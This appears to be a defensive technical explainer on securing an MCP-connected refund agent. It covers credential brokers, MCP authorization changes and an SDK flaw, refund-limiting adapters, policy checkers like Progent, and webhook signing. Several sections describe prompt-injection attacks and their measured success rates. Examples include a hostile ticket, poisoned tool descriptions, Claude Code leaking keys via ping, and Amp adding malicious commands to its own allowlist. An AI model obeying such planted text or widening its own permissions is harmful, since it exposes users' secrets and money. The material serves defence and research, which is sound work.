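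Even that doesn't stop an attacker who controls the running connector. He can't take the key, but he can make the connector sign anything until somebody removes him. Both sides also have to support the method. The July 2026 text has MCP clients send ordinary bearer tokens, and on the connector's other side, the shop depends on what its payment provider accepts.

#### A credential broker

A broker is a separate program that holds the credential so that neither the model nor the connector has to. The refund connector sends its request to the broker without a credential. The broker checks which connector sent the request and where it is going, adds the credential and forwards the request to the payment provider. Somebody who copies the connector's memory or logs therefore doesn't get the credential.

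A broker that holds the key and adds it to the connector's requests is the most useful of the four options when the provider offers only a permanent account key. The broker doesn't narrow what the key permits, but fewer programs can leak it. An attacker who controls the connector can still send requests through the broker, and if the broker checks only their destination, they can do anything the key permits. This makes the broker a confused deputy, so it also needs rules about which operations it will forward.

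Brokers also concentrate risk, as the Composio breach showed. A broker serving a single shop would be a much less attractive target, but the shop would have to maintain it.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

MCP launched without an authorization framework, and Dhamsania traces how later versions added one. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth 2.1, and the June 2025 version added the resource field to stop a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another service. The November 2025 version let clients use a web address as their ID. The fifth version went live on 28 July 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms, and was still the latest Dhamsania listed in mid-November.

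Its most important changes to authorization concern the mix-up attack. An MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. The attacker gets the client to begin a sign-in with his server but sends the owner's browser to an honest server's sign-in page. The owner sees a genuine page and approves. The honest server returns a code, and the client sends it to the attacker's server because the sign-in began there. An ordinary website usually offers a few login services that its developers have chosen, but an MCP client may meet a new authorization server each time its user adds a connector. Model Context Protocol cited this pattern of one client and many servers as the reason for the changes.

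The remedy is for the authorization server to include its name in the reply that carries the code, in a field called "iss" (issuer). Before opening the browser, the client records which issuer it expects. When the reply arrives, the client compares the two names character by character, and if they differ, it must not send the code anywhere.

Clients must check the name if it is present, but authorization servers only "should" send it. If a reply has no name and the authorization server never declared in its description that it would send one, the client goes ahead. In a mix-up attack, the client has read the attacker's description, which will not include that declaration, so the check works only if the honest server sends its name. The Model Context Protocol expects a later version to require servers to send it. Dhamsania advises developers to check the field before checking becomes mandatory,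 but it is already mandatory for clients that receive a name.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of differences from the November version, also clarifies that a client must store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. If a connector moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again.

The same version deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any program obtain an ID from an authorization server by asking for one. It suited MCP because a client could connect to a server its developer had never heard of. But an attacker can also register and choose a trustworthy-sounding name. When a client's ID is a web address, the authorization server reads the client's details from that address, so an impostor would need control of the site. This gives less protection to programs on a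 user's own computer, which receive the authorization code at a local address that another program there might claim. According to the specification, web-address IDs alone can't prevent this.

Research published on 1 December 2026 gives the decision some support. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that open registration could lead to account takeover at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, none of which it named. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports that each service also had another weakness. The possible weaknesses included sending codes to an attacker's address, accepting a consent form submitted from an attacker's site, and treating approval of an official AI integration as approval of a malicious one. In each case the user only had to be signed in and click a link. Salt's vice president of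 research, Yaniv Balmas, said that MCP had created no new OAuth flaw but "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow". The announcement did not report that anyone had exploited the flaws.

These attacks depend on faults in the consent step, so replacing the registration method wouldn't remove all of them. An advisory on FastMCP, which Mondoo reproduces, describes a variant of the confused-deputy attack on proxies in which the server asked for consent and the attacker gave it himself. He could then send the GitHub URL he received to someone who had used the server before. The server did not properly check that the returning browser was the one in which consent had been given. Cloudflare's library deals with this by setting a cookie that ties the approval to one browser.

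Removing sessions also stopped clients from getting into each other's sessions. Servers built with MCP's official Python software kit checked that each request carried a valid token, but not that the token's owner had started the session. According to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, a client that learned another's session ID could therefore get into that session. The IDs were random, so an attacker would have needed to find one in a log or on the network. Version 1.27.2 of the kit fixed this for servers that still use sessions.

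Much of the framework is unchanged from the November version. Authorization is still optional. The rules apply to connections over HTTP, while local servers should take their credentials from the environment they run in.

### The Python SDK flaw

The same Python software development kit (SDK) had not been checking that credentials went only to the right authorization server, a flaw that became public in September 2026. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarises the maintainers' advisory and the findings of Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw.

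Recall that a client learns from the connector where to sign in. The affected versions did not always check the answer. Suppose the shop's newsletter connector turns hostile, and the shop's agent uses a client secret, a long-lived password that identifies an application to its login service. The connector can redirect that secret in two ways:

- It can name an authorization server that the attacker runs. That server's description is consistent with its address, so comparing the two reveals nothing. The secret belongs to another issuer, however, and under the July rules the client must not use it here.
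- It can supply a description that names the real login service but gives the attacker's address for collecting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) covers almost exactly this case. If a client downloads a description from one address and finds another issuer's name in it, the client must reject it.

Without these checks, the client sent the attacker its client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE secret. PKCE is supposed to make a stolen code useless without the PKCE secret, but the attacker received both. Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid token with all the application's permissions. A short token lifetime would have helped little, because the client secret keeps working until somebody changes it.

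If the application signs in through a browser, a person still has to approve the request, though Cycode notes that the login page they see is genuine. The maintainers rated this form of the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity. They rated it 7.5 for two components that let programs sign in without anyone present. Those sign-ins involve no browser and no reply containing an issuer's name, so the new "iss" check can't help, and the client has to know in advance which issuer its secret belongs to.

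Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, fixed the flaw. The client now works out which login service it expects before it downloads any description, and it refuses a description that names a different one. But for the two unattended components, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", the setting that names the right service. This extra step is hard to avoid because a developer typed the secret into the program, and the software can't tell which service the secret belongs to until the developer names it. In version 1.30.0, the reminder to set it is a type of warning that Python hides by default, so some developers have probably upgraded and remained exposed.

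The flaw affected programs that used the kit as a client over HTTP with its own OAuth components. It didn't affect servers, local connections or clients that attach their own tokens. Developers who upgrade should also delete stored registrations once, because these aren't tied to an issuer. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its operator needs to replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

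The fix came about six weeks after the July specification. Months earlier, a bug hunter who publishes as felixbillieres had explained how a false description of its authorization server could mislead a client. He had reported the weakness to Anthropic, which confirmed that the attack was viable and closed his report as a duplicate. A public proposal to make issuer checks mandatory was already open on the MCP project's site. Getting the right rule into the software that developers use seems to have been harder than identifying it.

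### How connectors authenticate in practice

These rules don't apply to many connectors. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials. Static keys, which stay the same until somebody replaces them, accounted for 53%, and OAuth for 8.5%.

Astrix has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells protection for credentials of this kind. The figures also count a server that thousands of companies rely on the same as an abandoned one. And the count predates the July 2026 specification, so it can't show whether the newer rules have changed anything. But static keys were about six times as common as OAuth, and only a large error would reverse that.

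This is partly because local servers are not supposed to use MCP's OAuth procedure. They take credentials from their environment, which could contain a short-lived token but in practice often contains a permanent key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* describes the usual arrangement, in which the user pastes the key into a plain-text configuration file that the host reads when it starts the server. If both of the shop's connectors are local, a hostile ticket connector can read the refund connector's key from that file.

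Static keys can also leak from remote connections. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists another flaw in the Python kit, in which the client followed a server's redirects to any host and sent that host its custom headers, including any API key in them. An account key has no audience, so the payment provider would accept it from whoever received it. A leaked refund-only token would also work, but only until it expired.

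## How can an adapter limit the calls an agent makes?

A token scoped to refunds lets an agent refund any order for any amount, because the payment provider writes its scopes for every business it serves. The shop can set tighter limits with an adapter, an interface that sits between the agent and an external system and exposes only the operations a task needs.

### From a general API to a single operation

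A careless refund connector might give the model one tool that sends any request to the payment provider. The model would choose the operation, the account and the amount, and the connector would add the credential. An adapter replaces this with a tool called "refund_order", which takes only an amount and a reason. Suppose the help desk's complaint form makes each customer choose an order. When the model calls the tool, the adapter works through these steps:

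1. It takes the ticket number from the host, not from the model, and looks up the order the customer chose.
2. It checks that the order belongs to this customer and that nobody has refunded it already.
3. It checks that the amount is above zero, no more than the customer paid and no more than $50.
4. It counts the refunds it has issued in the past hour and refuses if there have been ten.
5. It writes the request to the provider itself, in the shop's currency, with the card that made the purchase as the destination.

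The instruction in the poisoned tool description to send refunds to a new clearing account has no effect, because the tool has no argument for a destination. The ticket that asks for refunds on the customer's last ten orders would pass an ownership check, because the customer did place those orders. The adapter still pays at most one refund, because each ticket gives access to a single order. If the attacker opened ten tickets, only the $50 cap and the hourly limit would restrict the refunds.

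Checking a tool's name but not its arguments can leave a large security gap. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many shell commands, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. The attacker planted instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. An adapter for "ping" could accept only addresses that a developer had approved.

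Separating reading from writing also helps. The shop can give the ticket tool a read-only credential and keep the strict checks for the few tools that change something. An agent with only read-only tools can't pay anyone, but reading still carries risk because tickets contain customers' details and sometimes hostile text.

The adapter can hold refunds above $50 until a person approves them. It should show that person the order and amount it is about to send, because a misled model may describe the refund wrongly. Goel (2026) warns in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that approvals are slow and that people tire of them. If most of the shop's refunds are under $50, the owner will see few requests and is more likely to read each one.

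A developer can write these checks into the adapter's own code or use a general-purpose checker such as Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which compares every tool call with a list of rules. A rule for the shop might allow "refund_order" when the amount is at most 50. Progent first applies the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, by default the agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of its task. The rules' conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so the adapter still has to look up the order and count the refunds.

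### How much a misled agent can lose

With a cap of $50 and a limit of ten refunds an hour, the agent can lose at most 10 × $50 = $500 in an hour. This holds even if an attacker chooses every word the model writes, because the calculation uses only the adapter's limits. The total loss depends on how long the attack lasts:

largest refund × refunds per hour × hours until somebody stops the agent

An attack that nobody notices from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning lasts 63 hours and, at $500 an hour, could cost $31,500. Adding a limit of $1,000 per calendar day would reduce this to $4,000, since the attack spans four calendar days.

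If the adapter resets its counter on the hour, an attacker can take ten refunds at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00, or $1,000 in about a minute. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes prevents this. With either method, honest customers will have to wait if an attacker uses up the ten refunds, or if a bad batch of kettles leads to many valid claims at once.

The bound holds only if the adapter is impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with and small enough to verify. These are the requirements for a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply this old idea from computer security in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

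The first requirement, that no other route to the payment API exists, is the most important for the shop. The adapter should be the only program on the shop's side that can make the provider pay. The agent could bypass the $500 limit if the provider's account key is also in a configuration file that the agent can read, if somebody left the old refund connector installed, or if the agent can use a browser in which the owner is signed in to the provider's website.

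To be tamper-proof, the adapter must keep its code, limits and count out of the agent's reach. All copies of the adapter must share one count, because three copies with separate counts would allow $1,500 an hour. The adapter must also check and update the count in a single step. Otherwise, when two calls arrive together, it may count nine earlier refunds for each and let both through.

Even a small adapter can have a costly bug, such as approving refunds of up to $5,000 because a developer stored a $50 cap as 5,000 cents and the amounts arrive in dollars. Such a bug is easier to find in a hundred lines of refund code than in a general payment library.

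The bound also excludes refunds that a person approves, and it doesn't ensure that the remaining refunds are justified. Ten customers who falsely claim that their kettles were cracked can still collect $500.

### Where to put the rule

The shop could write its $500 limit into the model's prompt, the host, a gateway, the MCP server or the payment provider's settings. A gateway is a separate program that passes calls from the host to the server. The table shows whether the limit would still hold after each kind of compromise.

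| Where the rule is | Model misled | Host taken over | MCP server taken over | Provider credential stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Host | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes, if the server accepts calls only from the gateway | No | No |
| MCP server | Yes | Yes, if the host can't reach the server's code or credential | No | No |
| Payment provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the credential can't change the limit | Yes, if the credential can't change the limit |

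A model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a base model with a least-privilege instruction in its prompt behaved safely in 220 of 440 episodes with unfamiliar MCP tools. After training on other kinds of task, it behaved safely in all 440, though the paper suggests that its tasks may have lacked variety. Training can clearly help, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker could make that many attempts by sending the shop a hundred tickets.

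The host is a good place for rules that depend on the task, because it has the conversation and the definitions of all the tools. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), which sorts MCP attacks by the component that should stop them, calls the host the "final programmable control point" before a tool call. That is true of calls the agent makes, but someone who steals the client token can call a remote refund connector without going through the host.

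A gateway lets the shop add rules to an agent whose code it can't change. Progent has a proxy mode for this, in which the user redirects the agent's traffic to Progent. According to Shi and colleagues, the proxy can't check tools built into the agent itself, because those calls never pass through it. Developers who can add a few lines to the agent's code can have Progent check the built-in tools too.

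A rule in the MCP server still applies when somebody steals the client token, so the server is a good place for the shop's adapter. The rule offers no protection if the server's own code is hostile, so the shop should write or at least review that code. A limit at the provider still applies after the most kinds of compromise, but the provider knows the least about the shop. It may be able to cap the day's refunds, but it can't tell whether a ticket mentions order 1043. The shop could restrict the agent to one order per ticket in the adapter and ask the provider for a daily ceiling in case someone steals the adapter's credential.

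### Rules that the agent can edit

Amp, a coding agent from the software company Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how planted instructions could make it add malicious commands to the list of those it could run without asking, or add an attacker's server to its configuration. Both changes led to unauthorised code running on the developer's machine. The check on commands worked as written, because the malicious command was already on the list when the agent ran it.

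The shop would have the same problem if it kept the $50 cap in a file and gave the agent a tool for writing files. A misled agent could change 50 to 5,000 and then issue a refund that satisfied the rule. Removing the file tool might not be enough. Goel points out that an agent in a restricted environment may be able to start deployment jobs with much broader privileges, and such a job could rewrite the file. The shop therefore has to keep the rules where neither the agent nor anything it starts can change them. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend making such files immutable to the agent and requiring a person to approve changes.

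### What agents do with and without checks

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when nothing checks their calls. They connected ten real MCP servers inside a resettable container, with 122 tools for work such as managing cloud systems and personal data. They had a language model generate 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and reword the malicious ones to sound plausible. They then planted malicious requests in the ordinary tasks and tested four models in two modes, running 500 attack cases for each combination.

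Agents that chose each step as they went carried out the attack in 90.55% of cases, and agents that planned the whole task first in 79.05%, for an average of 84.80%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may resist better. Zhang and colleagues tested no defence and did not report how many ordinary tasks the agents finished. They found that an ordinary request needed fewer than six tools on average, so limiting an agent to the tools for its current task would remove most of the 122 tools.

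Goel tested a list of permitted tools with GPT-5.1 on a task that only required reading and writing files. The agent used a shell it didn't need in four of ten runs without the list, even though no attacker was involved, and in none of the ten runs with it. The number of completed tasks fell from seven to six with the list, but with so few runs, that could be chance.

Checks inside the server have a more mixed record. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) built servers with common developer mistakes for email, document and cryptocurrency workflows. Their main benchmark tested four older OpenAI models against poisoned tool descriptions, hostile servers and instructions hidden in images. Of 2,592 attempted runs, 2,579 finished, and the attack succeeded in 31.9% of those. Hao and Tan tested their hardened servers separately and on a much smaller scale, so that figure doesn't measure how well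 the hardening works.

To harden the servers, Hao and Tan added lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive arguments and better logs, and removed instructions from the tool descriptions. This took an average of 27 lines of code per server. A code checker that had found 29 problems in the original servers found none in the hardened ones. Hao and Tan then compared the servers in actual use, with 36 runs for each workflow. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents.

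Hao and Tan attribute the rise to changes in agents' behavior after hardening that a code check can't predict. With so few runs, it could also be chance. The cryptocurrency result is more worrying, because half the attacks still worked on a server with a clean report. The server's new checks presumably missed some arguments that mattered.

Hao and Tan got clearer evidence of a successful check from a smaller test, in which they hid an attacker's destination in an image. The original server sent a message there in all five runs. The hardened server also sent a message in all five, but never to the attacker, so the check blocked a bad argument without stopping the work. They did not measure task completion in the three-workflow comparison, and the attacks came from fixed templates that were not adapted to the hardened servers.

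### Rules written for each task

Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, tested a more flexible approach in which a language model writes the rules for each task. In the latest version of their paper, they give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice emailed.

1. Before the agent reads any mail, the model writes a first policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
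2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If it doesn't, Progent applies the change automatically. If it does, as here, the change needs approval.
4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for this and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver flags the new permission, and the user can refuse it.

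Shi and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different legitimate hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop those attacks, because they use only calls the task requires.

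Other researchers have rerun Progent and got somewhat weaker results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that 24 of 629 AgentDojo attacks (3.8%) succeeded against Progent. The agent completed 59 of 97 tasks without attacks and 337 of 629 under attack. The same comparison included CaMeL, a stricter defence that fixes the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

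All these figures come from attacks that other people wrote before the test, but a real attacker would try to work around the defence. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including planted text that told the policy-writing model to allow every tool, and attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the exercise with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single handwritten template and regard stronger, automatically optimised attacks as an open question.

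In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to automate part of the attacker's work. The model repeatedly rewrites the planted text, learning only which versions succeeded. Five of the ten defences tested had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but only Progent still did against the rewritten attacks. A detector built to find planted instructions blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28% of the rewritten ones through. A check on the call seems harder to evade than a check on the text, at least for attackers with this much information.

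### Who writes the policy?

The shop's limits are easy to write because its agent does one job, but many agents take on whatever a user types. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such agents with phone apps, whose developers know in advance what the program will do and which permissions it needs. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the right policy lets the agent read that issue and write one comment. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes. By then the agent may have read text from strangers, so a policy based on everything it has read could reflect what those strangers want.

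Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions instead of naming an action. Nobody can write a tight policy for such a task before reading the document, and the attacker may have written part of it.

#### Developers

Developers can write rules before any attacker is involved, and can test them. Shi and colleagues report that handwritten rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero. But developers can study a benchmark's tasks and data in advance, which they may not be able to do in a real deployment. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which compares its own defence with Progent, similarly objects that Progent needs lists of allowed and blocked values that somebody derives by inspecting the agent's data.

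Developers also leave requirements out of the rules they code by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a model to turn agents' instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into formal rules. On a benchmark of medical tasks, these rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded ones.

One compromise is to use templates for common kinds of task, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests. The shop's adapter is in effect a template for refunds. Templates work well for repeated jobs but poorly for unusual ones.

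#### Models

Models can write a policy for any request in seconds. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a policy written from the user's request and never updated reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. With updates, the rate stayed below 5% for every policy-writing model they tried.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports less reassuring results for policies that a model wrote directly from ordinary language. When a rule depended on who owned something, 60% of the policies left that condition out, and when it depended on something's status, 44% did. In one kind of error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for any nurse. The shop's equivalent would be a policy that lets customers get refunds on anyone's orders. Such policies can pass a syntax check, so the mistake may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

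The two sets of results are compatible because AgentDojo measures whether particular attacks succeed, and a policy can be far too broad without any of those attacks exploiting that. The benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the policies are correct.

Another problem, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, is that if a model writes its own limits, text that manipulates the model can widen its authority. Progent avoids this for the first policy by writing it from the user's request, on the assumption that the request is honest. That assumption doesn't fit the shop, where the request comes from a customer it may never have dealt with. If a customer demands ten refunds in a ticket, a policy based on that ticket might allow all ten.

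A solver can catch some of these errors. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which models draft and revise policies, but a new set takes effect only after a solver confirms that it preserves certain fixed conditions. For the shop, one condition could be that no refund exceeds $50. Somebody still has to choose the conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, so no direct check can establish that a formal policy matches what a person meant.

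#### Users

Asking the user seems sensible because she knows what she meant, and it need not take much of her time. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates added permissions and needed approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero.

That result depends on the reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed someone with strong security awareness, who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. Approving everything automatically had already produced a rate of 1.0%, so even this ideal reviewer could improve it only slightly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to relax its rules when it updates them. The solver makes such a change visible, but a user who clicks "approve" out of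 habit will still let it through.

Users can also switch approval off. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a malicious support ticket that made Cursor, an AI code editor, leak secrets from a developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the connector that fetched the ticket, or for the agent's actions in general. Cursor offered both settings because constant approval requests make an agent less useful.

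These options work better together than alone. Progent lets developers set fixed rules that no policy for a single task can override. A model can narrow the permissions further for each task, and a person can decide the exceptions. If the shop's developer sets the $50 cap and the hourly limit, a model that writes a bad policy for one ticket can't raise the loss above $500 an hour. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't foresee every task, but can still cap daily spending.

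## How does a signed event show where a message came from?

The host gives the refund adapter a ticket number, which determines the order the adapter may refund. The host gets that number from the help desk's webhook, so an attacker who can send the host a webhook can choose the ticket.

Anyone can send requests to a webhook address, because it has to be reachable from the internet. *Verify signatures*, a guide from Openlayer, a company that tests AI systems, gives this as the reason for signing. HTTPS doesn't solve the problem, because it proves to the help desk that it has reached the shop but doesn't normally identify the sender to the shop.

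An agent that receives a webhook may read the whole message and decide what to do next, often with nobody watching, whereas an ordinary program reads a few fields and runs fixed code. Someone who can forge events can therefore start the agent at any time and write part of what the model reads, without opening a ticket. They can also run up the shop's bill, because each message starts a paid run of the model. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* recommends checking the signature before any further processing, partly to avoid spending server time on false deliveries.

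Keeping the webhook address secret is not enough, because addresses end up in logs and anyone who finds this one can use it. Accepting webhooks only from the help desk's network addresses may not be enough either, because a hosted help desk probably sends every customer's webhooks from the same machines. An attacker could open an account there and enter the shop's webhook address as the destination. His events would pass the network check, but they would have the wrong signature if each account has its own signing secret.

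### Computing and checking the tag

Most webhook signatures are tags computed with HMAC-SHA256, which combines a message with a secret that the sender and receiver share:

tag = SHA-256((K ⊕ opad) ‖ SHA-256((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ message))

K is the secret, padded to 64 bytes. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The fixed values ipad and opad turn the secret into two keys, one for each hash.

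The outer hash prevents someone who has seen one tag from computing a valid tag for a longer message. A single hash of the secret followed by the message would be simpler, but it would allow this attack. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its internal state after the last block, so an attacker could continue the calculation from there.

An attacker without the secret can try to guess the tag, but each guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. Guessing the secret may be much easier if a person made it up. An attacker who captures one event can try likely secrets on their own computer until one produces the right tag, so GitHub advises choosing a random string.

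Many services follow Standard Webhooks, an open convention for what to sign and how to send the tag. Openlayer uses it, as does Glean's *Triggers API*, an experimental service that notifies applications of events such as review requests. Suppose the help desk also uses it and reports at 10:00 on 7 October 2026 that the kettle from order 1043 has come back.

1. The help desk writes the event as a string of bytes, called the raw body, and gives it the identifier evt_812.
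2. It joins the identifier, the time in seconds since 1970 and the raw body with full stops: `evt_812.1791367200.{"ticket":5120,"order":1043,"status":"returned"}`.
3. It computes the tag of this text and sends the body with three headers, which contain the identifier, the time and the tag.
4. The host computes the tag again from what it received. If the two tags differ, it drops the message.
5. The host compares the time in the header with its own clock and rejects the message if they are too far apart. The verifier from WSO2, which makes software for managing APIs, allows 300 seconds by default.
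6. The host looks for evt_812 among the identifiers it has already accepted. If it finds it, it confirms receipt and does nothing more. Otherwise it stores the identifier and wakes the agent.

The table shows what happens to this event and to five attempts to abuse it.

| What arrives | Tag | Time | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine event at 10:00 | Matches | Current | New | Agent starts |
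| An invented event with a guessed tag | Wrong | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
| The genuine event with order 1043 changed to 1044 | Wrong | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
| An exact copy at 10:02 | Matches | Current | Already seen | Ignored |
| An exact copy at 15:00 | Matches | Five hours old | Not checked | Rejected |
| A copy at 15:00 with the time changed to 15:00 | Wrong | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |

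The last attempt fails because the tag covers the time as well as the body. If the tag covered only the body, an attacker could put a current time and an unused identifier on an old event, and it would pass every check.

Replay protection needs both the time and the identifier. A host that checked only the time would accept any number of copies for five minutes, so an attacker sending one a second could run the agent 300 times. With only identifiers to check, the host would have to store them forever, because an attacker could wait until it had deleted evt_812 and then resend the event.

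### Retries and duplicates

Legitimate senders may also send the same event more than once. Hightower Systems describes a webhook service that makes up to eight attempts over about 15 hours if the receiver doesn't confirm an event within ten seconds. A retry with the original time would fail the 300-second check, so Smithery, a company that connects applications to MCP servers, requires a new time and tag for each attempt. The identifier must stay the same so that the receiver can recognise the retry.

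This affects how long the host must store identifiers. To stop an attacker's copies, the host needs to store them for only ten minutes. Under a 300-second limit, that is the longest a tag can remain valid, which happens when the sender's clock runs five minutes fast. But if the host starts the agent and its confirmation gets lost, the help desk sends the event again, perhaps hours later, with a new, valid tag. If the host has deleted evt_812 by then, the agent processes the return twice. For a sender like Hightower's, the host should store identifiers for well over 15 hours.

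An agent can take more than ten seconds to finish a task. If the host waits for it before confirming receipt, the sender will treat the delivery as failed and retry, so the host should queue the event and confirm at once. It should also store the event's identifier and queue the event in a single database transaction. If the host stored the identifier first and crashed before queuing the event, it would reject the retry as a duplicate and the event would be lost. If it queued the event first and crashed before storing the identifier, the agent could run twice.

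As a second safeguard, the refund adapter refuses to refund an order twice. Agent Community relies on a similar check for its internal callbacks. Its signing scheme leaves replay protection to the receiver, which looks for an existing record of the same source event before queuing any follow-up action. This works well for actions that leave a record, but the agent might also email the customer, and a second copy of the event could cause a second email.

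### Mistakes in the check

The host must compute the tag from the exact bytes it received. Many web frameworks parse a JSON body automatically, and a developer may turn the parsed result back into text before checking the tag. That can change the spacing or write 40.0 as 40, which makes genuine events fail the check. This mistake is safe in itself, but it may tempt a developer to switch the check off.

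Code that handles a missing secret badly is more dangerous. It may skip the signature check, or use an empty string as the key, which an attacker can also use. A host should refuse to start without a secret.

The comparison can leak information. An ordinary text comparison stops at the first character that differs, so the time it takes can reveal how much of a guessed tag was right. An attacker who can measure that time precisely could work out a valid tag one character at a time. To prevent this, cryptographic libraries include a comparison that always takes the same time.

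Composio's *Set up triggers* describes streaming events to a developer's program over an open connection, without a webhook address or signing. A stranger can't simply post events to that connection, but a developer who tests only this way never runs the code that verifies signatures. Composio recommends this method only for basic prototyping.

These mistakes are easier to make because services differ so much. Panke (2026) finds wide variation in retries, identifiers and replay handling in *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics*, a draft proposal for common rules. Even one website can use several verification methods. For example, Agent Community's receiver for signed documents verifies webhooks differently from its internal callbacks. A shop that takes events from a help desk, a warehouse and a payment provider may need three verifiers, each of which could have its own bugs.

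It is hard to measure how much a working verifier prevents, and the five breaches described earlier give no evidence either way. The algorithm gives good reason to expect that the verifier stops outsiders from forging, altering or replaying messages, but no indication of how often they attempt this against agents.

### Shared secrets and public keys

A matching tag shows that whoever computed it had the secret. The shop has the secret too, so it could make up an event and tag it correctly. The shop knows whether it did so, but nobody else can tell from the tag. If the shop refunds a customer and later tells its payment provider that the help desk reported a return, the tag can't prove to the provider that the report came from the help desk.

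With a public-key signature, the kind DPoP uses, the help desk would keep the private key and publish the public one. Anyone could then check its signatures, but only the help desk could produce them. The shop could therefore show a signed event to its payment provider or an auditor as evidence that it came from the help desk. An intruder who copied everything on the shop's host still couldn't sign events as the help desk, whereas with HMAC he would find the secret there.

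A sender may also use the shared secret for encryption. At WSO2, four kinds of event carry a credential, which the sender encrypts with a key derived from the signing secret. This avoids a separate pair of keys, but anyone who steals the secret can both forge events and decrypt the credentials in any deliveries they have captured.

With public keys, the host must check that a key belongs to the help desk. If it downloads the key from an address given in the message, an attacker can sign the message with his own key and give an address that leads to that key. The Python SDK's client had a similar flaw because it relied on a connector's description of where to send credentials.

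A sender that uses one key pair for all its customers also has to name the intended recipient in the signed text. Otherwise the attacker could open his own account at the help desk and have that account's webhooks sent to the shop with valid signatures. The host would have to check that each event belongs to the shop's account, much as an MCP server checks a token's audience. Using a separate HMAC secret for each customer avoids this problem.

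A shared secret is simpler and good enough for a shop that receives events directly from one help desk. Public keys are worth the extra work when other people must be able to check an event or when the event passes through several companies' systems.
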